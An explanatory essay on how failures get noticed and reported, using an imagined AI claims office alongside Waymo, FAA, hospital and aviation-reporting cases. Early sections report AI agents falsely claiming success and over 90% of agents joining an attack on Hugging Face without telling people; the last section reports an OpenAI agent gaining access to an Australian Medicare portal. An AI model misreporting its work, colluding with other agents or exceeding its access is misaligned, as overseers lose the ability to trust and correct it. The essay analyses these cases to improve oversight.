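Training can reduce this variation. Feng and colleagues penalised a larger model for drifting from its original behaviour on puzzles it failed. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and answers that simply ended without an admission fell from 21% to 2%. In the smaller model, the same penalty made admission rates more consistent but reduced accuracy somewhat. These figures may not carry over to commercial agents, because the models were small and were doing puzzles, and a few experiments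 with other model families did not show the same large spread.

### Errors that the agent cannot see

To report an error, an agent has to check its work, recognise that something is wrong, and say so. Feng and colleagues found that these steps can fail separately. In one version of the puzzle, inserting the paragraph break that normally came before an admission made admissions more frequent, but adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make them more consistent. Telling a model about a failure is therefore not always enough to make it report the failure. When a model stays silent, the experiment cannot show whether it missed the error or noticed it and did not mention it.

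Training for honesty can help only with errors that the model can notice. The extraction agents that copy the bold figure from the garages' invoices would sincerely answer "no" if the office asked whether they had made a mistake. Suppose the agents make 400 errors a day, and only 100 of them involve contradictions that the agents can detect. The other 300 come from copying the bold figure, so even perfectly honest agents would report only a quarter of their errors. The office could give the agents the garages' price list, which would let them detect some of the other 300.

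Models can also report faults that aren't there. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested methods of getting models to describe hidden habits that the experimenters already knew about. With one method, 59% of responses described a distinctive habit that was not the real one. Another method cut this to 29%. If the office's agents reported those 100 visible errors but also wrongly reported errors in 5% of the 9,600 good claims, the reviewers would receive 580 reports a day, and only 17% would be correct.

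### Whether agents report one another

Another agent may notice failures that the first one cannot. Wu's system includes a model that criticises the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own program. It also reported that a text had been cut short when it had only received a sample.

An agent that notices a problem in another agent's behaviour may not report it to a person. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organisation METR examined an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It found that over 90% of the agents already active on a shared message board joined in, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

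The claims office should therefore not let an agent decide whether a person hears about a problem. If the reviewing agent's amount differs from the extraction agent's, ordinary software can hold the payment and notify a reviewer. To test whether the agents' own reports would add anything to this software check, the office could plant a visible fault in one agent and count how many of the others report it to a person.

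## Case studies: how backups and alarms behaved in real outages

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. The cars had requested help from a person when they were unsure, as the claims office would want its agents to do, but too many sent requests at the same time.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

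A Waymo car treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop and sometimes asks a person to confirm that its choice is safe. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's own account of the blackout, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. As the blackout went on and the city urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service in the area, ordered the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

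A few people can support a large fleet if the cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each need one answer every ten hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One person can handle this and be idle a third of the time. In a blackout, suppose each car meets a dark signal every 20 minutes and requests help at one in four of them. The cars then send ten requests a minute, enough to keep five people constantly busy. (These figures are invented because Waymo's account does not give the real ones.) In most common-cause failures, several nodes break together, but here the cars still worked and a shared cause made them all need the same backup at once.

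The 7,000 signals are only those that cars crossed successfully. Waymo does not say how many cars got stuck, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from this figure. If cars stalled at 70 other signals, they failed at about 1% of the signals they reached, but the rate would be about 9% if they stalled at 700.

A claims agent can stop with little harm because an unsettled claim sits in a queue, but a stopped car blocks a lane that ambulances and other robotaxis may need. Designers who make a machine stop whenever it is unsure therefore have to consider how stopping affects its surroundings, especially if hundreds of machines may stop together.

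Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also said it would revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. It did not mention adding staff to answer requests, so the main remedy is to have the cars send fewer. This should prevent the same backlog in the next blackout, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions, and a different event that makes many cars send requests at once could still overwhelm the staff.

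### Robotaxis in floodwater

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 18 November 2026, this time during a storm. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) gives the mayor's count of at least five cars stuck on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and the company's operators tried for half an hour before they managed to steer it remotely to the right-hand lane. Waymo had followed the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend the service until after 11 a.m.

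Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) compares the storm stoppages with the blackout. Both looked the same to other drivers, but the fault appears to be different. During the blackout, cars that could have driven on were waiting for confirmation, whereas the reports from the storm describe cars that could not get through water or did not attempt to. Those reports do not describe a surge of requests, but one rescue took half an hour, and it is unclear how quickly the operators responded.

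In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive into standing water on faster roads. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that later that month a journalist's Waymo got stuck three times on one journey through Atlanta. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and twice an employee had to reverse it out remotely. Waymo, which uses flash-flood advisories as one of its signals, said the streets had flooded before the weather service sent one.

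A car that does not recognise deep water has nothing to trigger a request for help until it is stuck. This makes it hard to decide how often cars should request help. Fewer requests will mean fewer blocked junctions in a blackout, but might also mean that more cars drive into deep water.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the flooding, after forecasters predicted another storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Here an outside signal triggered the reduction in service. This approach works for storms that forecasters predict, but it would not have helped in Atlanta or in the blackout.

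### Backups that failed along with the original

Conventional networks have similar weaknesses. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, had to halt departures nationwide in January 2023, at two Dallas airports in September 2025, and nationwide again in November 2026. AI did not cause any of these failures.

The first outage involved the system that distributes notices warning pilots of hazards along their route. Schaper (2023) reports in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* that contract staff deleted files by mistake while trying to fix problems with the system's database. The backup reportedly read the same damaged file. A standby database has to be up to date to be useful, but copying every change to it also copies every mistake. An older copy would have escaped the damage but lacked the latest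 warnings.

Departures stopped for only about 90 minutes, but airlines cancelled more than 1,300 flights and delayed over 11,000, because a late aircraft is also late for its next flight. The notices have a weakness even when the system works. A former pilot and air traffic controller told Schaper that pilots must review hundreds of them before each flight, though only two or three may be relevant.

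In Dallas, two cut fibre-optic cables affected both the primary and secondary paths for data from the area's radars, radios and computers, according to a letter from American Airlines' chief operating officer, who cited the FAA. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* describes the letter. The FAA also blamed L3Harris, the contractor that runs its communications network, for failing to make sure that the backups worked. The FAA had another way to release flights from their gates, but it was very slow. The halt to flights lasted about five hours, and American alone cancelled more than 530 flights that day.

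The explanation leaves open whether both cables were cut at the same time. If they were, the two paths were probably too close together, or exposed to the same work, and the remedy is to separate them. If one was cut earlier, the network had been running without a spare, and an alarm on the unused path could have prevented the outage.

### A router in Arkansas

The failure of 13 November 2026 led to the longest nationwide halt since September 2001. L3Harris was replacing old copper lines with fibre, and its technician was installing a router at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the installation in testimony quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and given up. When he returned, he did not know that the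 main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through, which sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and through the network.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gives the FAA's early figures. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised older equipment. A router in Amarillo, Texas, which L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier, also appeared to be flooding the network. The trouble began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and affected 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft flying at high altitude between airports.

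Controllers reported that radio and radar signals came and went, at times on both their primary and backup lines, according to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. A second line gives little protection if the equipment that manages both is overloaded. Intermittent signals also make it hard to know when to switch, because the backup may work during a test and fail a minute later.

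The FAA recognised within half an hour that something was seriously wrong, and halted departures at 3:54 p.m. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that an FAA employee helped trace the source to El Dorado hours after the trouble began. Cisco, which made the older routers, wrote in its review that L3Harris had prolonged the outage by detecting the instability late. L3Harris says its operations centre is fully staffed day and night. In November 2009, a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor had caused a similar failure, and the FAA found that the system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had also failed.

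Blocking the two sites stabilised the network, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. As a precaution, the FAA also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 flights were cancelled over three days. It also reports that the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air at the time all landed safely.

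The work took place on a busy Friday afternoon because officials regarded El Dorado as too remote to matter. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that officials had expected "limited to no impact" on the country's airspace. They had judged the risk by how much traffic the site handled, but it depended on what the site could send to the rest of the network.

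### Who says what went wrong

The new router came from Juniper Networks, owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The table compares HPE's explanation, given in International Business Times UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*, with the other explanations.

| Who | Explanation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford, FAA | The technician forced an installation on a faulty fibre line, which started a flood over the backup copper line | FedScoop |
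| Duffy, Department of Transportation | L3Harris misconfigured the router, which created a loop of data | KSL |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse | FedScoop |
| HPE | The new routers "did not fail" and worked as the installer had configured them | International Business Times UK |
| Cisco | L3Harris put routers with a broadcasting feature switched on at the edge of the network, when they belong at its centre | The Wall Street Journal |

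HPE's statement does not contradict the FAA's, because a router can work exactly as configured and still bring down a network if the configuration is wrong. L3Harris says it has asked "the router manufacturer" to change its software, while HPE says it received no such request. Both can be true if the manufacturer is Cisco, as three people briefed on the investigation said in The Irish Times' *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel outage* (2026).

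The main disagreement is over how much of the fault lies in this installation and how much in the network's design. A damaged fibre line at El Dorado does not by itself explain why a router in Amarillo contributed to the outage after three weeks in place. That suggests a weakness in the design, and Bedford himself spoke of "a dormant vulnerability". If so, repairing one line or retraining one technician will not be enough.

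All of this is preliminary. When Bedford testified on 1 December, the FAA had not yet spoken to the technician. The next day, Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of it. He also accused L3Harris of withholding its logs, but the company says FAA officials began reading them the day after the failure. Each company has a commercial interest in its version, and the FAA and Duffy's department were seeking $50 billion for new equipment.

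### The case against backups

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *normal-accident theory*, developed in the 1980s, holds that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Backups can make matters worse because they add parts, connections and controls that can fail in their own ways. In Downer's account, Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its behaviour hard for even its designers to predict.

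Downer illustrates the danger of adding backups with an imaginary aircraft. It can fly on one engine, each engine independently fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ, where the last term is the probability that every engine fails without exploding. The risk is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two and 3.9% with four, so the second engine makes the aircraft much safer but the next two make it less safe. Four engines would be safer than two only if fewer than about one failure in 22 was an explosion. Boeing used a similar argument, with very different figures, to defend putting only two engines on its 777.

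If Bedford is right, the copper line at El Dorado did something similar. It was there to keep one radio site connected, but it also gave a badly configured router a path into the rest of the network. Without that line, the failed installation might have cut off only El Dorado.

Backups can also make people too confident to believe an alarm. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after the aircraft flew into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. (The engines restarted once the aircraft had descended out of the ash.)

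Backups and warning devices can also give false signals. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that such signals in the American missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear war. Critics of redundancy argue that it spreads responsibility, because everyone can assume that somebody else is watching. The aftermath of 13 November offers some support for this. The companies seemed to blame one another on a call before Thanksgiving, according to people familiar with it. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy acknowledged the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

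Sagan and others also suspect that people take more risks when they know they have a backup. The outages provide no good evidence for this. The technician may have forced the installation because he trusted the copper line, because he had already failed once and wanted to finish the job, or for some other reason.

### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlap between parts of an organisation, which managers tend to see as waste, can make the whole more reliable. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others later studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. They argued that overlap works if people watch constantly for small failures, treat each one as a possible sign of something larger, and have enough time and authority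 to act. In 1987, Rochlin and colleagues, whom Downer cites, counted redundancy among these organisations' main strategies and criticised managers who cut it to improve efficiency.

Human backup depends partly on spare time. Navigation teams on US Navy ships share knowledge and keep their workloads light enough for members to monitor and help one another. The people answering requests from Waymo's cars during the blackout had no such spare time, and neither do the claims office's reviewers, who spend under ten minutes on each claim.

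People can also improvise when every planned backup has failed. In July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and fragments cut all three of the hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had considered the loss of all three impossible, so the crew had no training for it. They still regained some control by adjusting the power of the two remaining engines, and some of the passengers survived the landing. Both Perrow's supporters and his opponents can use this case as evidence, because the backups failed together but the crew found a partial substitute.

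On 13 November, flights stopped but no aircraft crashed. Controllers still had some working frequencies and radar feeds, followed established procedures and stopped new departures while they landed the aircraft already in the air. Here too, the assessment depends on the definition of "acceptable service". The system remained stable if that means nobody gets hurt, but failed badly if it means passengers reach their destinations.

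A high-reliability theorist would also look closely at 21 October. An installation that fails for no known reason is the kind of small failure that high-reliability organisations are supposed to investigate. L3Harris had three weeks to test the fibre line before its technician tried again. On this reading, the network's complexity was manageable, but the people running it were not attentive enough.

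Duffy has suggested hiring an outside company to help monitor the network and oversee L3Harris's work. Landau's argument supports this, because a second observer may notice what the first misses. But by Sagan's argument, each company may watch less closely because the other is watching, as the partners in Cymek's study did when only their joint result counted. The FAA could reduce that risk by recording which company detects each fault.

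Researchers cannot tell from the outages which theory is right, because Perrow's supporters can attribute any accident to complexity and their opponents can attribute it to a lack of attention. The choice of cases also biases the conclusion. Researchers who study accidents will find backups that failed, while those who study organisations with good records will find backups that seem to have worked, without learning how many other organisations had the same habits and worse luck.

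Even the failure rate depends on what one counts. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. Its project covers more than 4,400 facilities and is about 70% complete, so the 13 November failure might count as one in roughly 3,100 upgrades. But NBC Palm Springs' *FAA Pauses New Juniper Router Installations After Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites senators who said that only 69 of the new Juniper routers were in operation. One failure in 69 would be alarming, and there would be two if Amarillo were counted separately.

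A better test would need a log of every time a backup line took over, including the times no passenger noticed, and a comparison with similar sites that have no backup. Until someone collects that data, the cases are most useful for showing particular ways backups fail, and are weak evidence for whether a system should have more backups or fewer.

### Automation that hides other automation

In many systems, machines now correct other machines. *Risks Out-of-Control* (2025), a set of slides by the safety researcher David Woods, summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. They found that one automated system can hide the fact that another is misbehaving or wrongly configured. It may also compensate for the fault until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder for the crew to recover from.

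Suppose one engine gradually loses power and the autopilot keeps the aircraft straight by correcting a little more each minute. The flight feels normal. When the autopilot reaches its limit, it hands control back to the pilots. The aircraft starts to roll at once, and they have seconds to find a problem that has been growing for half an hour. The autopilot has worked as a backup, but it has also kept the pilots from noticing the failure.

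Rayo and colleagues also found that complex automation can hide connections between supposedly separate backups, which then behave like a single point of failure. Automatic alarms sometimes missed failures or gave false warnings that prompted the crew to do the wrong thing, and many alerts at once could make the important one hard to notice. Crews were still central to resolving the failures, mostly by changing which automated systems were in control. The slides do not include the number of cases, out of 18, that showed each problem.

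A minor warning can draw attention away from a more serious change, as in an accident that Downer describes. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines flight near Miami were so absorbed by a faulty landing-gear light that they did not notice the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft flew into the Everglades, and 101 of the 176 people on board died.

In the claims office, a checking agent that silently corrected wrong repair costs could hide a rise in extraction errors from 100 to 1,000 a day, much as a voter can hide a broken replica. If the checking agent then stopped, staff would probably look for the cause of the wrong payments in that agent rather than in the extraction agents, which had been getting worse for months.

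## Surveys and reporting schemes: whether people report failures

The technician who gave up installing a router at El Dorado on 21 October had encountered an early sign of the fault that halted flights three weeks later. A log may record that an installation stopped, but often only the person who was there knows that something was odd, and others find out only if that person tells them.

### Hospital units with more errors on record

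*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) found that better-led hospital units had more recorded drug errors, although Amy Edmondson had expected them to make fewer. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days. In a separate survey, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a questionnaire about their unit. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings).

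Edmondson's explanation is that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors. Some of her evidence supports this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors that also appeared in the charts, where willingness to report matters less. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were not linked to leadership. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the questionnaires, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient told him that the manager made her feel "on trial".

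With only eight units, though, chance could easily produce a gap between correlations of 0.79 and 0.31. The questionnaire's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Edmondson also acknowledges that the study cannot separate errors made from errors detected. The study gives no evidence that open units make fewer errors, although people often cite it as if it did.

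Three years later, in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) gave the idea its usual name, *psychological safety*. She defined it as a belief shared by a team's members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. Among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety also did more of what she calls learning behaviour, which includes asking for feedback and discussing errors. The sample gives better evidence than the earlier eight units, but the study concerns how teams behave in general and does not test whether a high error count is a sign of candour.

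Later research mostly shares that limit. A 2017 meta-analysis of 136 samples by Frazier and colleagues found that people in psychologically safe groups share more information and learn more from one another. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023) surveyed over 650 nurses and nurse managers and also linked psychological safety to speaking up. Such surveys make Edmondson's explanation more plausible, but they rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Confirming the explanation would require comparing reports with the errors that actually occurred.

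### What a count of reports measures

People can report an error only if they notice it, and they may then decide not to. The expected number of reports is therefore the number of errors multiplied by the share that people notice and by the share of noticed errors that they report.

Suppose one team of reviewers at the claims office makes 100 errors in a month, notices 80% of them and reports 90% of the ones it notices. It files 72 reports. Another team makes 200 errors, notices 60% and reports 20% of those, so it files 24. A manager who compares the two counts will think the second team is three times as safe, although it made twice as many errors. If the manager then sets a target of fewer reports, both teams can meet it by reporting fewer of the errors they notice.

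An audit can reveal the difference. If an auditor independently rechecks a random tenth of the second team's claims, they should find about 20 errors, of which the team will have reported two or three. That puts the reporting share at roughly 12%, and 24 reports divided by 0.12 gives the true figure of 200. The office can also distinguish inattention from a lack of candour, because a reviewer who corrects an amount without reporting it has evidently noticed the error. But neither count will include errors that the auditor also misses, for example by copying the bold price from the garages' invoices.

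Existing records can sometimes reveal failures too, without relying on anyone's willingness to confess. At Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, the radiology chief Kim Adcock used years of patient records to find tumours that radiologists had missed on mammograms, and showed each radiologist how their own misses compared with the acceptable range. Even experts were expected to miss 10–15%, so a pattern over years was much more informative than a single miss.

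Hospital researchers also disagree in practice about how to interpret the counts. A 2007 study of other nursing units treated fewer reported medication errors as a benefit of safer working habits, and found that the benefit was greater where nurses trusted their manager. This result and Edmondson's could both be right, even though trust should bring more reports. If trust makes people report a larger share of errors and the number of reports still falls, the number of errors must have fallen even further. But reports alone can't establish that this happened.

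### Problems that people fix and never mention

Fear is only one reason people don't report failures. Edmondson and Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for good nursing. Something went wrong with the work nearly once an hour. Usually it was an obstacle, such as a missing drug or missing information, and nobody would have blamed the nurse for it. In 93% of cases the nurse worked around the problem, for instance by taking supplies from the next unit, which then ran short. The nurse mentioned the problem to someone who might be able to fix the cause in only 7% of cases, even though the researchers counted passing remarks.

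The nurses had little time to do more than work around these problems, which already took up 15% of their day. In their workplace culture, people also admired those who coped alone and considered it rude to bother a busy colleague. A workaround is the human version of a retry, in that the patient gets the drug but the fault in the supply system stays hidden.

A reviewer at the claims office who gets 50 claims a day might correct the same garage's invoice every morning for a month without mentioning it. It might help to put a button beside the corrected amount that sends the claim to the people who maintain the extraction agents, because pressing it would take two seconds. Reassuring the reviewer that nobody will be punished would not help much.

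### How aviation collects reports

Aviation's largest reporting scheme grew out of a crash in December 1974. The crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

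The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme had received no reports after six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the pilots' union argued that the same agency could not also receive the reports. NASA, which has no such power, began receiving them instead, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

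Anyone involved in aviation can send NASA a report, on paper or online. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They identify urgent hazards and group reports of the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may phone the reporter, whose name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. The reports they select for full analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

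The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names still attached. Crime reports go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and accident reports go to the accident investigators and the FAA.

Reporters get limited protection in return. The FAA may not use an ASRS report in enforcement, with the same exceptions, but it can still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar data or a controller. In that case it can still find the pilot in violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) are met:

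- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so a pilot who suspects that a controller has already noticed a mistake has a good reason to report it. The FAA might have discovered these mistakes anyway, but the reports also include the pilot's explanation of why they happened, which radar data cannot supply.

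Because reports are confidential, NASA can't ask the reporter anything more once it has returned the identification strip. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports. The FAA notes, as an example, that senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

### What the reports can show

The FAA advises against using reports to NASA's scheme to work out trends or how incidents are distributed, because the number of reports depends on more than the number of incidents. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39% fall in 2020 came when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so it doesn't show that flying became safer. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the scheme's first years to over 8,800 a month in 2023, but flying did not become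 22 times as dangerous. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 18 times as many reports as mechanics did. This may reflect how many of each there are, what they see, how well they know the scheme, or how much they stand to lose without its protection.

The number of separate events in the reports is at best a minimum for how often something happens. The public database gives an even lower minimum because it contains only the reports that analysts selected.

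A single report can nevertheless be enough to reveal a hazard. In 2023, NASA passed on a concern about a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while they wait) near a navigation beacon. The FAA found that the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for it, and arranged a correction. Neither chart looked wrong by itself, so the failure was silent until somebody compared the two. NASA cannot order anyone to act on such alerts. By the end of 2023, it had sent out 7,436 of them from about 2.07 million reports, or one for every 278.

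The claims office could copy part of the pilots' reporting scheme by having reviewers report to someone outside their chain of command. Removing names would protect reviewers less than it protects pilots, because in a team of ten the details of a claim may be enough to identify the author. Several insurers could avoid this problem by sharing one recipient, who could also warn all of them about the garages' new invoices.

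### Staff who hide their use of AI

Reviewers may also hide how they did their work. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, with fieldwork starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge reflecting tension*). More than 32,000 of them were workers, and 58% of the workers intentionally used AI at work regularly (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

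In a survey about AI use at work, over half of employees said they avoided revealing when they had used AI for their work and presented its output as their own. Two in three relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes. Most used free public tools such as ChatGPT rather than ones their employer provided, so the employer would have no log of that use.

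These shares count people, so they don't show how much work people secretly gave to AI. Someone who hid using a chatbot to polish one email counts the same as someone who hid using it to judge every claim. People who conceal AI use from their manager may also conceal it from a researcher, so the survey may miss some of them. KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI, helped pay for the study, although the university team says it worked independently. The fieldwork is nearly two years old, and since then attitudes may have relaxed or heavier use may have given people more to hide.

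When people check the work of machines, the main danger is that their checks may stop being independent of the machines. Suppose 100 of the 500 claims that reach an office's reviewers each day contain a wrong amount, and a reviewer who reads the invoice catches 80% of these errors. The office expects 20 errors to get through. Now suppose the reviewers, who have under ten minutes per claim, secretly paste half of the invoices into a chatbot that runs on the same model as the extraction agents. The chatbot tends to repeat the agents' mistakes, so the reviewers catch only 20% of the errors on those claims. In total, they now catch 50 errors a day and miss 50, while the office still records every claim as approved by a person.

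A chatbot from a different company would repeat fewer of the mistakes, but it would still repeat some. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. The office could also misjudge its agents. If it estimates their error rate from the reviewers' corrections, the rate will appear to fall from 80 errors a day to 50, and the managers may decide they need fewer reviewers.

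Hiding AI use also discourages people from reporting its failures, because a reviewer who reports that a chatbot misread an invoice reveals that they used one. Half of the employees in the survey said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues or supervisors, which leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake.

Banning chatbots would probably make reviewers hide their use better. The office could instead provide a chatbot built on a different model from the one the extraction agents use, record when reviewers use it, and promise not to hold that against them. It could also test for hidden use by planting claims, some with mistakes that the agents' model usually detects and some with mistakes that it usually repeats. A reviewer who reads the invoices should catch a fair number of both kinds. A reviewer who catches nearly all of the mistakes the model usually detects, but almost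 none of those it usually repeats, is probably relying on the model.

### Reports between organisations

An AI developer that discovers a failure affecting another organisation may have commercial reasons not to report it. Two recent laws require developers to report some of these failures.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (voluntary) | Somebody believes that aviation safety was at risk | None, but ten days to qualify for protection | NASA |
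| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after the provider becomes aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
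| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Death or injury from loss of control of a frontier model or tampering with it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or, in imminent danger, an authority such as the police |

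California's law has applied since January 2026 and lets members of the public report through the same channel. The European duty covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

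Under Article 26 of the Act, a company that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first, then the authority. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, lets them send an incomplete report and fill in the details later, so they can warn the authority before anyone fully understands the cause.

Both laws mostly require reports only after serious harm, whereas ASRS also accepts reports of near misses and confusing charts. ASRS would have accepted a report from the airline crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, but a comparable near miss involving AI would often fall outside both laws, as would the claims office's £80 overpayments, however many there were.

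In 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Unless the government had detected the access itself, it could not use that time to examine its records or close the route the agent had taken.

With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have been on time only if it had learned of the access on or after 26 August. But California's reporting duty probably would not apply to portal access that caused no death or injury, unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California. Neither law's deadline determines when the owner of the affected system finds out.
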